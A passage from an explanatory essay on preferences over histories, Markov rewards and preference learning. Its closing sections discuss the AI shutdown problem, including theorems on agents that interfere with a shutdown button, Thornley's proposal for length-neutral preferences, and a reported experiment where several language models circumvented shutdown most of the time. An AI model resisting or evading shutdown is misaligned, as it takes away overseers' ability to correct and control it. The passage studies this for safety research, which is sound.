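| Better-paid accountant | 0 | 11 | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Musician | 10 | 0 | 4 | 6 |

She prefers the better-paid accountant's job to the ordinary one, but has no preference between either of them and music. Suppose that if she gives up the ordinary job, she has a chance $q$ of getting the better-paid one and otherwise becomes a musician. She prefers this gamble only if $6.6q + 4(1-q) \ge 6$, which requires $q$ to be at least 77%. If $q$ is smaller, she may reasonably keep the ordinary job.

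Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) formalises the defence. Petersen states a rule for choosing between whole plans, proves that an agent following the rule avoids plans that are worse than an available alternative, and argues that the agent need not come to behave as if its preferences were complete.

### The value of what comes in between

Most of these results give no value to the time between trades:

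| Case | What the intermediate states are worth | What the agent uses from the past |
|---|---|---|
| Gustafsson's and Rabinowicz's pumps | Nothing | Nothing |
| fbacus's tickets | Nothing, since nobody wears a ticket | Nothing |
| The traveller | As much as any other month | How recently she lived in each city |
| The seabird | The food it eats in each hour | Nothing, if it can see which foods are present |
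| Wentworth's subagents | Nothing, but a subagent can veto them | The topping it has now |
| Thornley's and Petersen's replies | Nothing | Options it has turned down, or a plan |

A money pump is more convincing if the intermediate states are worthless, because the victim then has no benefit to offset her loss. But the same assumption makes the objection that an agent passes up guaranteed gains look stronger than it is. An agent with mushroom pizza is guaranteed to gain by going through anchovy to pepperoni only if the anchovy stage takes no time or nobody minds it.

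Suppose instead that the agent eats one pizza a week, and the route consists of $k$ weeks of anchovy followed by $m$ weeks of pepperoni. Compared with mushroom, the meat-lover loses 1 in each week of anchovy and gains 1 in each week of pepperoni, for a net change of $m - k$. The fish-lover gains every week. If $k > m$, the meat-lover loses overall and has a good reason to veto the route, so an agent that stays with mushroom has not passed up a sure gain.

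## Working out how much of the past to keep

The traveller needs to know only how recently she lived in each city, and Thornley's agent needs only a list of the options it has turned down. State augmentation means adding facts about the past to the state until nothing else about the past matters, but it is hard to tell when the state includes enough.

### Merging histories

One way is to start by treating every history as a separate state, then merge two histories if they meet two conditions. They must end in the same physical state (here, the same home), and every future plan must be worth the same after either history, both now and after the agent has carried out any part of the plan.

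Keep the tenant's monthly values of 5 in the noisy flat (A), 2 on the sofa (B) and 8 in the quiet flat (C), but suppose that her back starts to hurt after two months on the sofa, so a third or later month in a row is worth −1. A month anywhere else cures her. If she stays on the sofa, the coming months are worth:

| Months in a row on the sofa so far | Next month | The month after | The month after that |
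|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Staying one more month separates a stay of one month from a stay of two. Nothing separates two months from seven, because every further month on the sofa is worth −1 in both cases, and leaving resets the count. Where she lived before the sofa makes no difference either. So the only fact to remember is whether her present stay on the sofa has reached two months. Write $B_1$ for a stay of one month and $B_2$ for a longer one. Four enlarged states now do the work of the 59,049 ten-month histories:

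| Now in | Noisy flat next | Sofa next | Quiet flat next |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 5, then in $A$ | 2, then in $B_1$ | Not possible |
| $B_1$ | 5, then in $A$ | 2, then in $B_2$ | 8, then in $C$ |
| $B_2$ | 5, then in $A$ | −1, then in $B_2$ | 8, then in $C$ |
| $C$ | 5, then in $A$ | 2, then in $B_1$ | 8, then in $C$ |

The extra fact can change a choice. Two tenants are on the sofa today, one after a month and the other after five. Each will leave town in three months. Until then, she can either go back to the noisy flat or spend one more month on the sofa and two in the quiet flat, with a moving cost equivalent to 1. The noisy flat is worth 15 to both. The sofa and quiet flat together are worth $2 + 16 - 1 = 17$ to the newcomer and $-1 + 16 - 1 = 14$ to the other tenant, so the newcomer stays on the sofa and the other goes back to the noisy flat. A modeller who records only addresses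 sees preferences that depend on the past, while one who records the enlarged states sees two tenants in different states.

The modeller can find the four states without listing any histories, by starting with the three homes and splitting them only when necessary. The modeller has to split B because the next month on the sofa is worth 2 after some stays and −1 after others. After that, a given move from a given state always leads to the same next state, so the splitting can stop. If the pain began in the fourth month instead, the first split would leave stays of one and two months together. Another month would keep the one-month stay in that group but move the two-month stay into the group where the next month is painful. The modeller would therefore have to separate these two stays as well, making three sofa states.

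Other tastes require more memory. If the pain depended on her total months on the sofa, with or without breaks, she would have to keep the count after moving out, which would make eight enlarged states. If each month in a home were worth less the more months she had already spent there, she would need a running total for every home, which gives 165 possible states after ten months.

### The smallest state that will do

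Haskell turns this kind of merging into a theorem. In Haskell's model, an agent decides how much to consume in each period, while a physical state, such as the condition of the economy, changes by itself. (The tenant chooses her own physical state, so the theorem covers her only by analogy.) The agent's preferences rank pairs consisting of a past and a plan. In plain words, the axioms are:

- At each date, the agent can rank all such pairs, and the ranking is transitive.
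- A small enough change in past or planned consumption never reverses a strict preference.
- Suppose two plans start with the same consumption. If the agent will find one at least as good as the other whatever happens next, the agent finds it at least as good now.
- In the last period, the ranking agrees with a given score for complete histories.
- More consumption now is better, provided that what follows is equally good either way.
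- The ranking of risky futures doesn't depend on present consumption, as long as the futures themselves are equally good.

With a further technical condition on risk, these axioms let the modeller value a plan one period at a time, by combining present consumption with the value of what follows. At this stage, the way of combining them may still depend on the whole history. Haskell then merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, if every plan has the same value after both, and if these conditions still hold after one more period with the same consumption and new physical state. Each resulting group of histories is a "preference-augmented state".

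The condition about the next period matters even when two histories give every plan the same value today. Suppose two tenants have each earned a month of reduced rent, one for this month and the other for next month. If neither discounts the future, any given plan is worth the same to both. A month later, only the second tenant still has the reduction to come, but a modeller who had merged their histories could not tell the two tenants apart.

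Haskell proves that the preference-augmented state is the coarsest record of the past that supports the period-by-period valuation, because one can work it out from any other record that does. For example, a modeller could record exactly how many months in a row the tenant has been on the sofa. The modeller could then tell whether the stay has reached two months, but couldn't work out the exact number just from knowing that it has.

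A planner who looks only at this smaller state can do as well as one who remembers everything, as long as the agent's options also depend only on that state. This condition can fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's preferences. If the tenant's friend lets her sleep on the sofa for only three months in any one year, the planner has to count those months even if the tenant doesn't care how many there have been.

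The smallest adequate state can still be large. In some of Haskell's examples, the past can be summarized very compactly. A habit stock is a single number, and someone learning which of several theories is true needs only the current probability of each. But with other preferences, it might never be possible to treat two different histories as the same state.

How small the state can be also depends on what the modeller wants it for. In one of Haskell's examples, a person's anxiety $m_t$ is her estimate of the chance of a disaster in the next period. It changes according to

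$$m_{t+1} = \alpha m_t + (1 - \alpha)\, d_{t+1},$$

where $d_{t+1}$ is 1 if a disaster happens and 0 if it doesn't. With $\alpha = 0.8$, an estimate of 10% rises to 28% after a disaster, then falls to about 22% after a quiet period. Anxiety also makes her worse off directly, by an amount proportional to $m_t^2$. Haskell remarks that her behaviour might reflect either her pessimism or this direct cost. In this particular formula, however, she can't change her anxiety by consuming more or less. The direct cost is therefore the same under every plan and has no effect on her choices.

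A modeller who only wants to predict a person's choices could treat two pasts as the same if the only difference is that one makes every later plan worse by the same amount. Haskell's rule keeps those pasts separate because it counts this difference in value. That suits a modeller who wants to measure how well off the person is, but people can't choose between pasts, so their choices can't confirm the difference.

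### Clocks and broken plans

Haskell's model ends at a fixed date and has a separate set of enlarged states for each period. A tenant who plans over ten months would have at most 40 combinations of state and month. A modeller could also include the month in the state. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo (2026), in *Here, there and everywhere*, describe this as a classical device, since including time in the state turns any dependence on time into dependence on the state in ordinary planning problems.

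Including time in an agent's preferences doesn't make her stick to a plan, though, and Haskell's axioms assume that she never disagrees with her later self. The present-biased tenant does, because she plans the detour through the sofa and then rejects it on the day. Possamaï and Rodriguez Polo study agents like her, for whom there is no single best plan. They distinguish three kinds of behaviour. A precommitted agent makes a plan at the start and follows it regardless. A naive agent makes a new plan at each date and assumes that this one will last. A sophisticated agent predicts what her later selves will do and chooses accordingly, as if those selves were other players in a game.

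If the offer of the sofa and the quiet flat stays open, a precommitted tenant who plans in January will move in February. Each month, a naive one will put off the move until the next. A sophisticated one won't move either, but she won't expect to, because she knows that starting is worth −0.6 to whichever self has to start, while never going is worth 0. The three tenants have the same tastes and could have identical pasts up to January, so the modeller couldn't use any record of the past to tell them apart.

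### When the present state is enough

Sometimes the modeller needn't add anything. In reinforcement learning, the usual reward depends only on the latest state and action, which makes it a Markov reward. Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" is that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2023), Bowling, Martin and colleagues worked out what conditions preferences must meet for the hypothesis to be true.

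The argument begins with preferences over probability distributions on finite histories, and four axioms from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. The preferences must be complete and transitive. They must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't change which is better. The fourth axiom is continuity, which means that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Preferences meet these four conditions if and only if they rank distributions by the expected value of some utility function $u$, which gives each history a number.

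The four axioms already allow the utility of a complete history to be written as a sum of rewards, where the reward for each step is the amount by which it raises the utility of the history so far. Maximising total reward is therefore the same as maximising utility. But the reward for a step can depend on everything before it, so an agent might need a perfect memory to calculate it.

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Let $t \cdot X$ be the history $X$ with one step $t$ put before it. The axiom requires each step $t$ to have a fixed factor $\gamma(t)$, between 0 and 1, such that for all $X$ and $Y$

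$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot X) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,Y \;\sim\; \frac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t \cdot Y) + \frac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,X.$$

The fractions are probabilities and $\sim$ means indifference. If $\gamma(t) = 1$, both sides are fair coin tosses between two histories, one of which has the extra step before it, and the agent doesn't mind which history has to wait. In terms of utility, the axiom requires that

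$$u(t \cdot X) - u(t \cdot Y) = \gamma(t)\,\bigl(u(X) - u(Y)\bigr).$$

So putting the same step before two histories may shrink the gap between them, but it must shrink every gap by the same factor.

Setting $Y$ to the empty history, which has a utility of 0, gives the rule for a Markov reward:

$$u(t \cdot X) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(X), \qquad r(t) = u(t).$$

Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if they have this form. The factor can differ from one step to another. If it is the same for every step and less than 1, the formula is ordinary exponential discounting.

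The tenant with the bad back breaks the fifth axiom if the modeller records only her address. Without discounting, two months in the noisy flat are worth 10 and two on the sofa are worth 4. Now put a month on the sofa before each:

| Histories compared | Gap on their own | Gap after a month on the sofa |
|---|---|---|
| $AA$ and $BB$ | $10 - 4 = 6$ | $12 - 3 = 9$ |
| $A$ and $B$ | $5 - 2 = 3$ | $7 - 4 = 3$ |

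Two-month histories need a factor of 1.5 and one-month histories need a factor of 1, so no single factor for a month on the sofa fits both.

This failure can reverse her choice between two lotteries. Suppose lottery $X$ gives her a 30% chance of $AA$ and a 70% chance of $B$, while $Y$ gives her a 30% chance of $BB$ and a 70% chance of $A$. She prefers $Y$, which is worth 4.7, to $X$, which is worth 4.4. If she has to spend a month on the sofa before either lottery, $X$ is worth 6.4 and $Y$ only 5.8, so she prefers $X$.

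The four enlarged states fix this. A month on the sofa now counts as one of three steps, depending on whether she starts it from another home, from $B_1$ or from $B_2$. The rewards for those steps are 2, 2 and −1, and every factor is 1. Putting a sofa month before $BB$ now changes the rest of the history, because her first and second months on the sofa become her second and third, so the axiom no longer compares those histories. Splitting Herb's outcomes removed his cycle in a similar way, but it left nothing to predict. These four states recur, so one choice in $B_2$ is still evidence about the next.

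Adding memory doesn't solve every problem. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. If it dislikes variance in its total strongly enough, it should always choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is exactly 1. To do that, it must remember the first amount. They attribute the problem to the fifth axiom and propose adding information to the state. This produces the right choice, but the diagnosis seems incomplete, because a penalty on variance also violates independence.

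For example, suppose an agent values a gamble at its mean minus three times its variance. It prefers a certain 1 to an even chance of 1 or 2, which is worth $1.5 - 0.75 = 0.75$. If each option is then mixed half and half with a certain 2, the certain 1 becomes an even chance of 1 or 2, worth 0.75, and the gamble becomes a 25% chance of 1 and a 75% chance of 2, worth about 1.19. The agent's preference reverses, although nothing has happened yet for it to remember.

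### Two-state counterexamples

Some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer who knows which policies are acceptable and wants a reward that makes exactly those policies the best. They give two examples where no such reward exists, each with only two states and two actions.

In one task, an agent must take a different action in each of two states, but either assignment is acceptable. Suppose a host alternates between a town house and a country house. She wants to serve red wine in one and white in the other, but she doesn't care which goes where. Let $r_1$ and $w_1$ be the rewards for red and white in town, and $r_2$ and $w_2$ the rewards in the country. The two acceptable policies are worth $r_1 + w_2$ and $w_1 + r_2$ per round trip. Serving red everywhere is worth $r_1 + r_2$, and serving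 white everywhere is worth $w_1 + w_2$. The values of the two acceptable policies have the same sum as the values of the two unacceptable ones, so the acceptable policies can't both be better than both of the others. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies both rewards for a house by the same weight.

Bowling and colleagues trace this case to the fifth axiom. After red in town, white is better in the country, and after white in town, red is better. Under that axiom, adding the same step to the start of two histories can shrink the gap between them but can't reverse which one is better, so these two preferences can't both be represented.

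The fix is to record which wine she last served at the other house and give a reward of 1 whenever today's wine is different. She can begin with either wine, and her best policy after that is to always serve one in town and the other in the country. Excluding the first evening, this takes four enlarged states, two for each house.

Abel and colleagues mention a similar but more familiar task. An agent on a grid must always move in the same direction, but any of the four directions is acceptable. If the state is only the agent's position, no Markov reward makes those four policies better than all the others. Adding the direction of the last move to the state is enough, since the reward can then be 1 each time the agent repeats that direction.

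In their other counterexample, the only acceptable policy takes action 2 in the left-hand state and action 1 in the right-hand state, but the agent starts on the left and never reaches the right. A policy that takes action 2 in both states produces the same behaviour, so no reward can favour one over the other, and remembering more of the past would not help. Bowling and colleagues rule out such preferences by assumption, since they rank policies only by the histories that result. A designer who cares what the agent would do on the right could sometimes start the agent there, or could include its instructions in the state.

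These cases are not rare. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, all in small environments, and in nearly every setting a Markov reward could express only some of the sets. The share it could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also give an efficient method that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists, provided the designer can fully describe the environment. A modeller can use this method to check whether the present state is enough before adding anything to it.

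It is worth working out how much of the past to keep, because memory takes a lot of resources. Abel and colleagues doubt that an agent could realistically learn rewards that depend on whole histories, since the number of histories grows so quickly with their length. A reward that depends only on the last wine or the last direction avoids that growth.

### A cliff that needs no memory

A Markov reward can also fail because the discount factor is too rigid. In an example from Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, an agent walks for ever along a cliff with a high, a middle and a low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Pitis gives a value to each of seven walks, then looks for rewards that fit them with a discount factor of 0.9:

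| Walk | Value given | Value with a factor of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| From the middle, down at once | 80 | 80 |
| From the middle, down after one more period | 70 | 70 |
| From the top, down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| From the top, down twice after one more period | 60 | 60 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |

The walks that wait for one period cause the trouble. On the high path, waiting lowers the value from 70 to 60. Discounting alone would lower it only to 63, so the period must be worth −3. An endless series of such periods is then worth $-3/(1 - 0.9) = -30$, but Pitis gave that walk a value of 50. The same calculation for the middle path gives −2 a period and −20 in all. These rewards also rank the high path below the middle one, the opposite of the order Pitis chose.

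No other fixed factor does better. For any $\gamma$ below 1, the calculation gives

$$V(\text{high}) - V(\text{middle}) = \frac{(60 - 70\gamma) - (70 - 80\gamma)}{1 - \gamma} = -10,$$

whereas the difference should be +50.

The rewards still lead the agent to go down at once, which is the best walk. More generally, Pitis proves that if preferences satisfy seven axioms and a best policy exists, some Markov reward with a fixed discount factor makes that policy best and gives it the right value. The values of other policies can be wrong. These errors would matter if someone closed the last drop to the low path, because an agent on the high path would then jump to the middle and stay there, although Pitis values the high path much more.

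Pitis solves this by letting the discount factor vary. If a period on the high path has a reward of 25 and a factor of 0.5, waiting once and then jumping is worth $25 + 0.5 \times 70 = 60$, and staying for ever is worth $25/(1 - 0.5) = 50$, as required. A reward of 0 and a factor of 0.875 give the required values for the middle path, and the agent doesn't have to remember anything. The theorem of Bowling and colleagues allows the factor to vary in this way, so the cliff example counts against a fixed discount factor, not against Markov rewards as such.

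Memory can repair the example too. Keep the factor at 0.9, but record whether the agent has already spent a period on its present path. Let the first period of waiting on the high path be worth −3, as before, and every later one $53/9$, or about 5.9. Staying for ever is then worth

$$-3 + \frac{0.9 \times 53/9}{1 - 0.9} = 50.$$

Assigning −2 to the first period on the middle path and $2/9$ to each later one brings the total to 0. The other five walks keep their values, so one yes-or-no fact is enough for all seven.

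The two repairs give different values to walks that are not in the table. If the agent waits on the high path for two periods and then goes down twice, the walk is worth 55 with Pitis's varying factor and 59 with the version that uses memory. A modeller could ask the agent, or its designer, which is right. If the answer is 55, and longer waits also fit Pitis's figures, a fixed factor of 0.9 would need a different reward for every period on the high path: −3 for the first, about 1.4 for the second, about 3.9 for the third, and so on. The agent would have to count the periods it had spent there, which would be unnecessary with a factor of 0.5 on the high path.

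## Applying the test to AI systems

The cliff example began with a table of seven values that Pitis wrote down. Designers of AI systems rarely have such a table, and often learn what people want by asking them to choose between short clips of behaviour, such as two videos of a robot crossing a room.

### Learning from short clips

A program that learns from these choices needs a model of how people make them. In the usual model, which Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017, a person adds up the rewards within each clip and tends to choose the clip with the higher total. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) object in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* that this leaves out what the person expects to happen after the clip ends.

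In a version of their example, a robot stands on square 2 of a six-square corridor. Each step gives a reward of −1, and a treasure on square 6 is worth 10. In one clip the robot takes one step left, to square 1. In the other it takes two steps right, to square 4. The rewards add up to −1 and −2, so the usual model predicts that people will prefer the clip in which the robot walks away from the treasure.

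Knox and colleagues proposed in 2024 that people judge how good each decision was. The advantage of an action is the value of taking it minus the value of the best action available. From square 2, the robot can still earn $10 - 4 = 6$. If it steps left, it can earn only 4, so that step has an advantage of −2. Each step right is the best move, so its advantage is 0.

Marklund and Van Roy's own model adds the future that the person expects to the rewards in the clip:

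$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T).$$

Here $s_T$ is the state in which the clip ends. The three models score clips as follows:

| Clip | Sum of rewards | Sum of advantages | Rewards plus expected future |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step left from square 2 | −1 | −2 | 4 |
| Two steps right from square 2 | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| One step right from square 5, onto the treasure | 9 | 0 | 9 |

Someone who judges decisions would be indifferent between the last two clips, since the robot makes no mistakes in either, but someone who looks at how things are going would prefer the clip that ends on the treasure. Without chance or discounting, the sum of advantages is the third score minus the value of the starting square. The last two models therefore give the same ranking of clips that start on the same square, if the person is right about what can happen next.

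If she is wrong, they can lead a learner to different conclusions. Suppose she thinks a robot leaving square 1 to the left will reappear on square 6. She then thinks the clip with the step left ends one step from the treasure, so she scores it at $-1 + 9 = 8$ and chooses it. A learner that knows there is no shortcut, and assumes she knows it too, can use advantages to explain her choice only by concluding that the left end of the corridor is rewarding in itself, which mistakes her false belief for something she wants.

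The model with an expected future can distinguish a large reward on square 1 from a reward she expects afterward, because the expected future cancels out when two clips end on the same square. The learner could have her compare one step left with left, right, left, which both end on square 1. If square 1 itself held a large reward, she should prefer the longer clip, which arrives there twice. She prefers the shorter one, so square 1 must attract her because of what she expects to follow.

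Marklund and Van Roy start from two axioms about a person choosing between clips. The first is that a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action, can express her preferences about endless futures. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the whole future she imagines following it. They prove that, under these axioms, some combination of rewards and expected futures fits her choices, and that the rewards in any such combination also rank endless futures correctly. The theorem can't help to decide whether the past matters to her, because the first axiom already assumes that a Markov reward is enough.

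The tenant with the bad back shows what can go wrong. Her first two months on the sofa are worth 2 each, and every later month in a row is worth −1. Suppose she leaves town after each clip, so nothing in it affects her future. Clips of one, two and six months on the sofa are then worth 2, 4 and 0 to her. A learner that records only her address might fit a monthly reward $b$ and an expected future $v$ to the shortest and longest clips:

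$$b + v = 2, \qquad 6b + v = 0.$$

The solution is $b = -0.4$ and $v = 2.4$. These values imply that she slightly dislikes the sofa but expects something good to come of it. In fact, she likes the sofa at first and expects nothing to come of it. The mistake shows up on the two-month clip, where the learner predicts a value of 1.6 but she values it at 4.

Recording whether her stay has reached two months would fix this. But the clips must then include enough earlier history to show this, because a month from the middle of a long stay looks just like a month from the start.

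### Serving people who discount differently

A system that serves several people may need a memory even if none of them cares about the past. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, begins with two goals in one person. Each period she can either work or play. Work brings 0.3 a period with a discount factor of 0.9, and play brings 0.5 with a factor of 0.5. Adding up the two discounted totals gives:

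| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play for ever | 1.00 |
| Work for ever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work for ever | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then work for ever | 3.18 |

She decides to play once and then work. If she adds up the goals in the same way next period, she faces the same table and decides to play once more. She ends up playing forever, which is the worst of the four plans.

Pitis shows that no Markov reward can avoid this kind of problem while meeting some mild conditions. The combined preferences must follow expected utility, remain consistent over time, and be indifferent between two plans whenever every goal is. The method for combining goals must work whatever the individual preferences are and give each goal some weight.

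The conditions on expected utility and indifference force the combined value to be a weighted sum, $w_1V_1 + w_2V_2$, apart from a constant. Suppose the agent takes one action and then follows plan $\Pi$. Discounting each goal by its own factor makes the future part of the total

$$w_1\gamma_1V_1(\Pi) + w_2\gamma_2V_2(\Pi).$$

If the combination has a Markov reward and a discount factor $\gamma$ of its own, the future part must instead be

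$$\gamma\,\bigl(w_1V_1(\Pi) + w_2V_2(\Pi)\bigr).$$

These agree for every plan only if $\gamma_1 = \gamma_2 = \gamma$. The proof does not hold if the goals share a discount factor, and in that case a Markov reward is enough.

If the factors differ, the agent can stay consistent by multiplying each goal's weight by that goal's own factor after every period:

| Periods completed | Weight on work | Weight on play |
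|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.03 |

After one period of play, working for ever is worth $0.9 \times 3 = 2.70$. Playing again and then working is worth $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 2.68$. So she starts work, as planned.

The agent needs only one extra number for each goal, which is far less than a whole history. If the discount factors are fixed, it needs only a count of the periods that have passed, because the weights depend only on that count. It needs to keep track of its path only if the discount factors depend on where it goes or what it does.

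The same rule is harder to accept when the goals belong to different people. Suppose a household robot serves Alice, whose monthly discount factor is 0.9, and Bob, whose factor is 0.5. The robot gives them equal weight at first, but after five months a favour for Bob must be worth about 19 times as much as a favour for Alice before the robot will choose it. Bob doesn't object at the start, because he hardly cares about month five. When that month arrives he cares a great deal, but the robot is still following a plan based on his earlier preferences.

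Pitis responds to this objection by proposing that the weights drift part of the way back towards their original values each period. He tries this on a version of the work example in which the person gradually comes to want play only once every ten periods. If she commits fully to her first plan, she never plays again after the first period, and the plan is worth 3.20 to her at the start. If the old weights keep 90% of their influence each period, she plays once, works for 14 periods and then plays every tenth period. This is worth 3.105 to her at the start, only about 3% less. If the agent ignores the old weights altogether, the result is worth 2.635 to her at the start.

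No theorem determines how much the first self should give up. Pitis also leaves open how to set the combined discount factor, which he calls a normative question. The designer of such a robot has to decide how long Bob's original wishes should bind him.

### What coherence arguments support

Some writers on AI risk argue from coherence that a capable system will avoid exploitable preferences and so act like a utility maximiser. Most utility maximisers, they add, will resist being turned off. Coherence alone does not establish this last step if the system's preferences may range over histories, because, as Shah pointed out, such preferences fit any behaviour, including shutting down whenever anyone asks. Restricting preferences to future states, as Byrnes does, would strengthen the argument, but someone would then have to show that real systems have such preferences.

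A 2024 theorem by Thornley includes the missing premise as an explicit assumption. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes the theorem and criticises how people use it. The theorem concerns an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or try to press it. Most of the assumptions are familiar requirements such as transitivity. The last is that the agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button. Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what would follow if nobody presses the button will try to stop anyone from pressing it.

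For example, suppose the agent values continuing to run at 10 and shutdown at 4. If it leaves the button alone, the chance of a press is 50%, so leaving it alone has an expected value of 7. If it interferes, the chance falls to 10%, so interfering has an expected value of 9.4.

Thorstad replies by adding to the history a request that the agent shut down. The request may change the agent's beliefs. If it now sees a 20% chance that carrying on will cause a disaster worth −100, carrying on is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 = -12$, and it would rather shut down. The request may instead change what the agent wants. An agent that subtracts 3 points for disobeying people values interference at only 6.4 after a request, so it leaves the button alone. Without a request, it still interferes. This second agent violates the theorem's last assumption, and the only fact about the past needed to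 describe it completely is whether anyone has asked it to shut down.

The reply shows that the theorem doesn't make resistance to shutdown inevitable, but not that developers know how to train an agent to respect shutdown requests in every situation. Thornley doubts they can do so reliably, partly because what counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want, which is complicated.

An experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, which Thorstad discusses, gives some idea of how much a request can change a model's behaviour. The researchers gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers instructed the models to comply with shutdown, the rate fell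 to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that this instruction took priority over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

One earlier sentence therefore changed what most of these models did in the same situation. It's hard to say whether that sentence changed a preference, because the models already had an instruction to solve the problems and the new sentence also gave them information about what the user wanted.

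### Preferences only between histories of the same length

In 2025 Thornley proposed a way to make agents allow shutdown without first teaching them what people want. Developers would train an agent to have preferences between many histories of the same length, but none between histories of different lengths. Length is the number of steps before the agent receives a shutdown signal. A ranking of states can't express this condition, because two histories may pass through the same states and differ only in length.

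Under Thornley's behavioural definition, an agent prefers one option to another if it always picks the first, and lacks a preference between them if it sometimes picks each. An agent that lacks a preference in this sense therefore has incomplete preferences, like the pizza agent with two subagents.

Thornley argues that such an agent would not resist shutdown half the time, because a competent agent never chooses between two definite lengths. Resisting and allowing shutdown both leave some chance of an early shutdown and some chance of a late one, so the agent can compare them length by length. He adds the condition that an agent without a preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. The agent therefore takes an option that is at least as good as the other at every length and better at some length.

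In one of his examples, an agent cares only about making paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one:

| Option | Total if shut down early | Total if shut down late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises the average number of paperclips resists shutdown. Thornley's agent allows it, because doing so gives the agent one more paperclip whether the shutdown comes early or late. Even with an aim as foolish as making paperclips, the agent will not give up paperclips to stay switched on.

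With a few more conditions on how the agent trades off gains at one length against losses at another, Thornley derives a stronger result. An ordinary agent values option $X$ at

$$\sum_{l} P(l \mid X)\, u(X \mid l),$$

where $l$ is a length and $u(X \mid l)$ is how good $X$ is on average if the history has that length. Thornley's agent uses

$$\sum_{l} c_l\, u(X \mid l),$$

with weights $c_l$ that don't depend on $X$. It ignores the probabilities of different lengths and acts as if nothing it does could change them. It can still invest. If one option pays 1 dollar now and another pays 3 dollars later, and developers give most of the weight to the longer history, it waits for the 3 dollars.

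The same feature makes the agent reckless. Suppose honest work earns 1 dollar and carries a 1% chance of early shutdown, while theft earns 2 dollars and carries a 99% chance. If the agent avoids early shutdown, it earns another 100 dollars either way. Work earns an average of 100 dollars and theft earns 3. But theft earns a dollar more whether or not shutdown comes early, so Thornley's agent steals. He accepts this but says people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft. That answer is reasonable when the damage is a few dollars, but much less so when the first reckless act does lasting harm.

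A subtler problem arises when the agent can act before it learns something relevant. Suppose it has 2 dollars, and a coin toss will decide whether it gets a chance to earn 3 more. If it does nothing, it has a 50% chance of a late shutdown with 2 dollars, a 40% chance of an early shutdown with 2, and a 10% chance of a late shutdown with 5. Before the toss, it could build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf only if the toss goes well. That would cut the chance of an early shutdown to 10% and raise the chance of a late one with 5 dollars to 40%. The average amount the agent has in a late shutdown would rise from 2.50 to 3.33 dollars, while the average in an early shutdown would stay at 2, so the agent builds the robot.

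If the robot costs a dollar, the choice reverses, because the averages with the robot become 1 and 2.33, compared with 2 and 2.50 for doing nothing. Thornley expects such precommitments to cost enough in practice to deter the agent. The agent's safety then depends partly on someone keeping that cost high.

Thorstad objects that the proposal reduces performance too much. Carissa Cullen and colleagues tested it in 2026 on simple agents that collect coins on a grid, where stepping on a button postpones shutdown. They scored an agent's neutrality by how evenly it spread its choices over the possible run lengths, and its usefulness by the share of the available coins it collected, given the length of the run. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both scores.

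This measure of usefulness leaves out what an agent loses by ending up in the short game. Suppose a short game offers 1 coin and a long game offers 100. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects 100. A perfectly neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 50.5 on average, yet both score 100% for usefulness. The loss grows without limit as the long game's payoff rises. Thorstad compares this to someone who reasons that, whether or not he goes to jail, he will be better off not having paid his taxes.

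The arithmetic is right, and Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure differs from the ordinary idea of usefulness. But the proposal's aim is an agent that gives up coins rather than pay to postpone its own shutdown. The loss is also more limited than it looks, because a history's length depends only on when the shutdown signal comes. A rubbish-collecting robot can still wait for a gap in the traffic, since a collision would ruin its work without changing when the signal comes. Whether the loss is worth accepting depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown when it matters, and Thorstad thinks there is little evidence that they would.

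During training, developers lower the agent's reward when it keeps choosing the same length in successive rounds, but they prevent it from seeing which lengths it chose before. Because the reward depends on past choices that the agent can't see, the agent learns to vary its choices at random.

### What researchers have measured in language models

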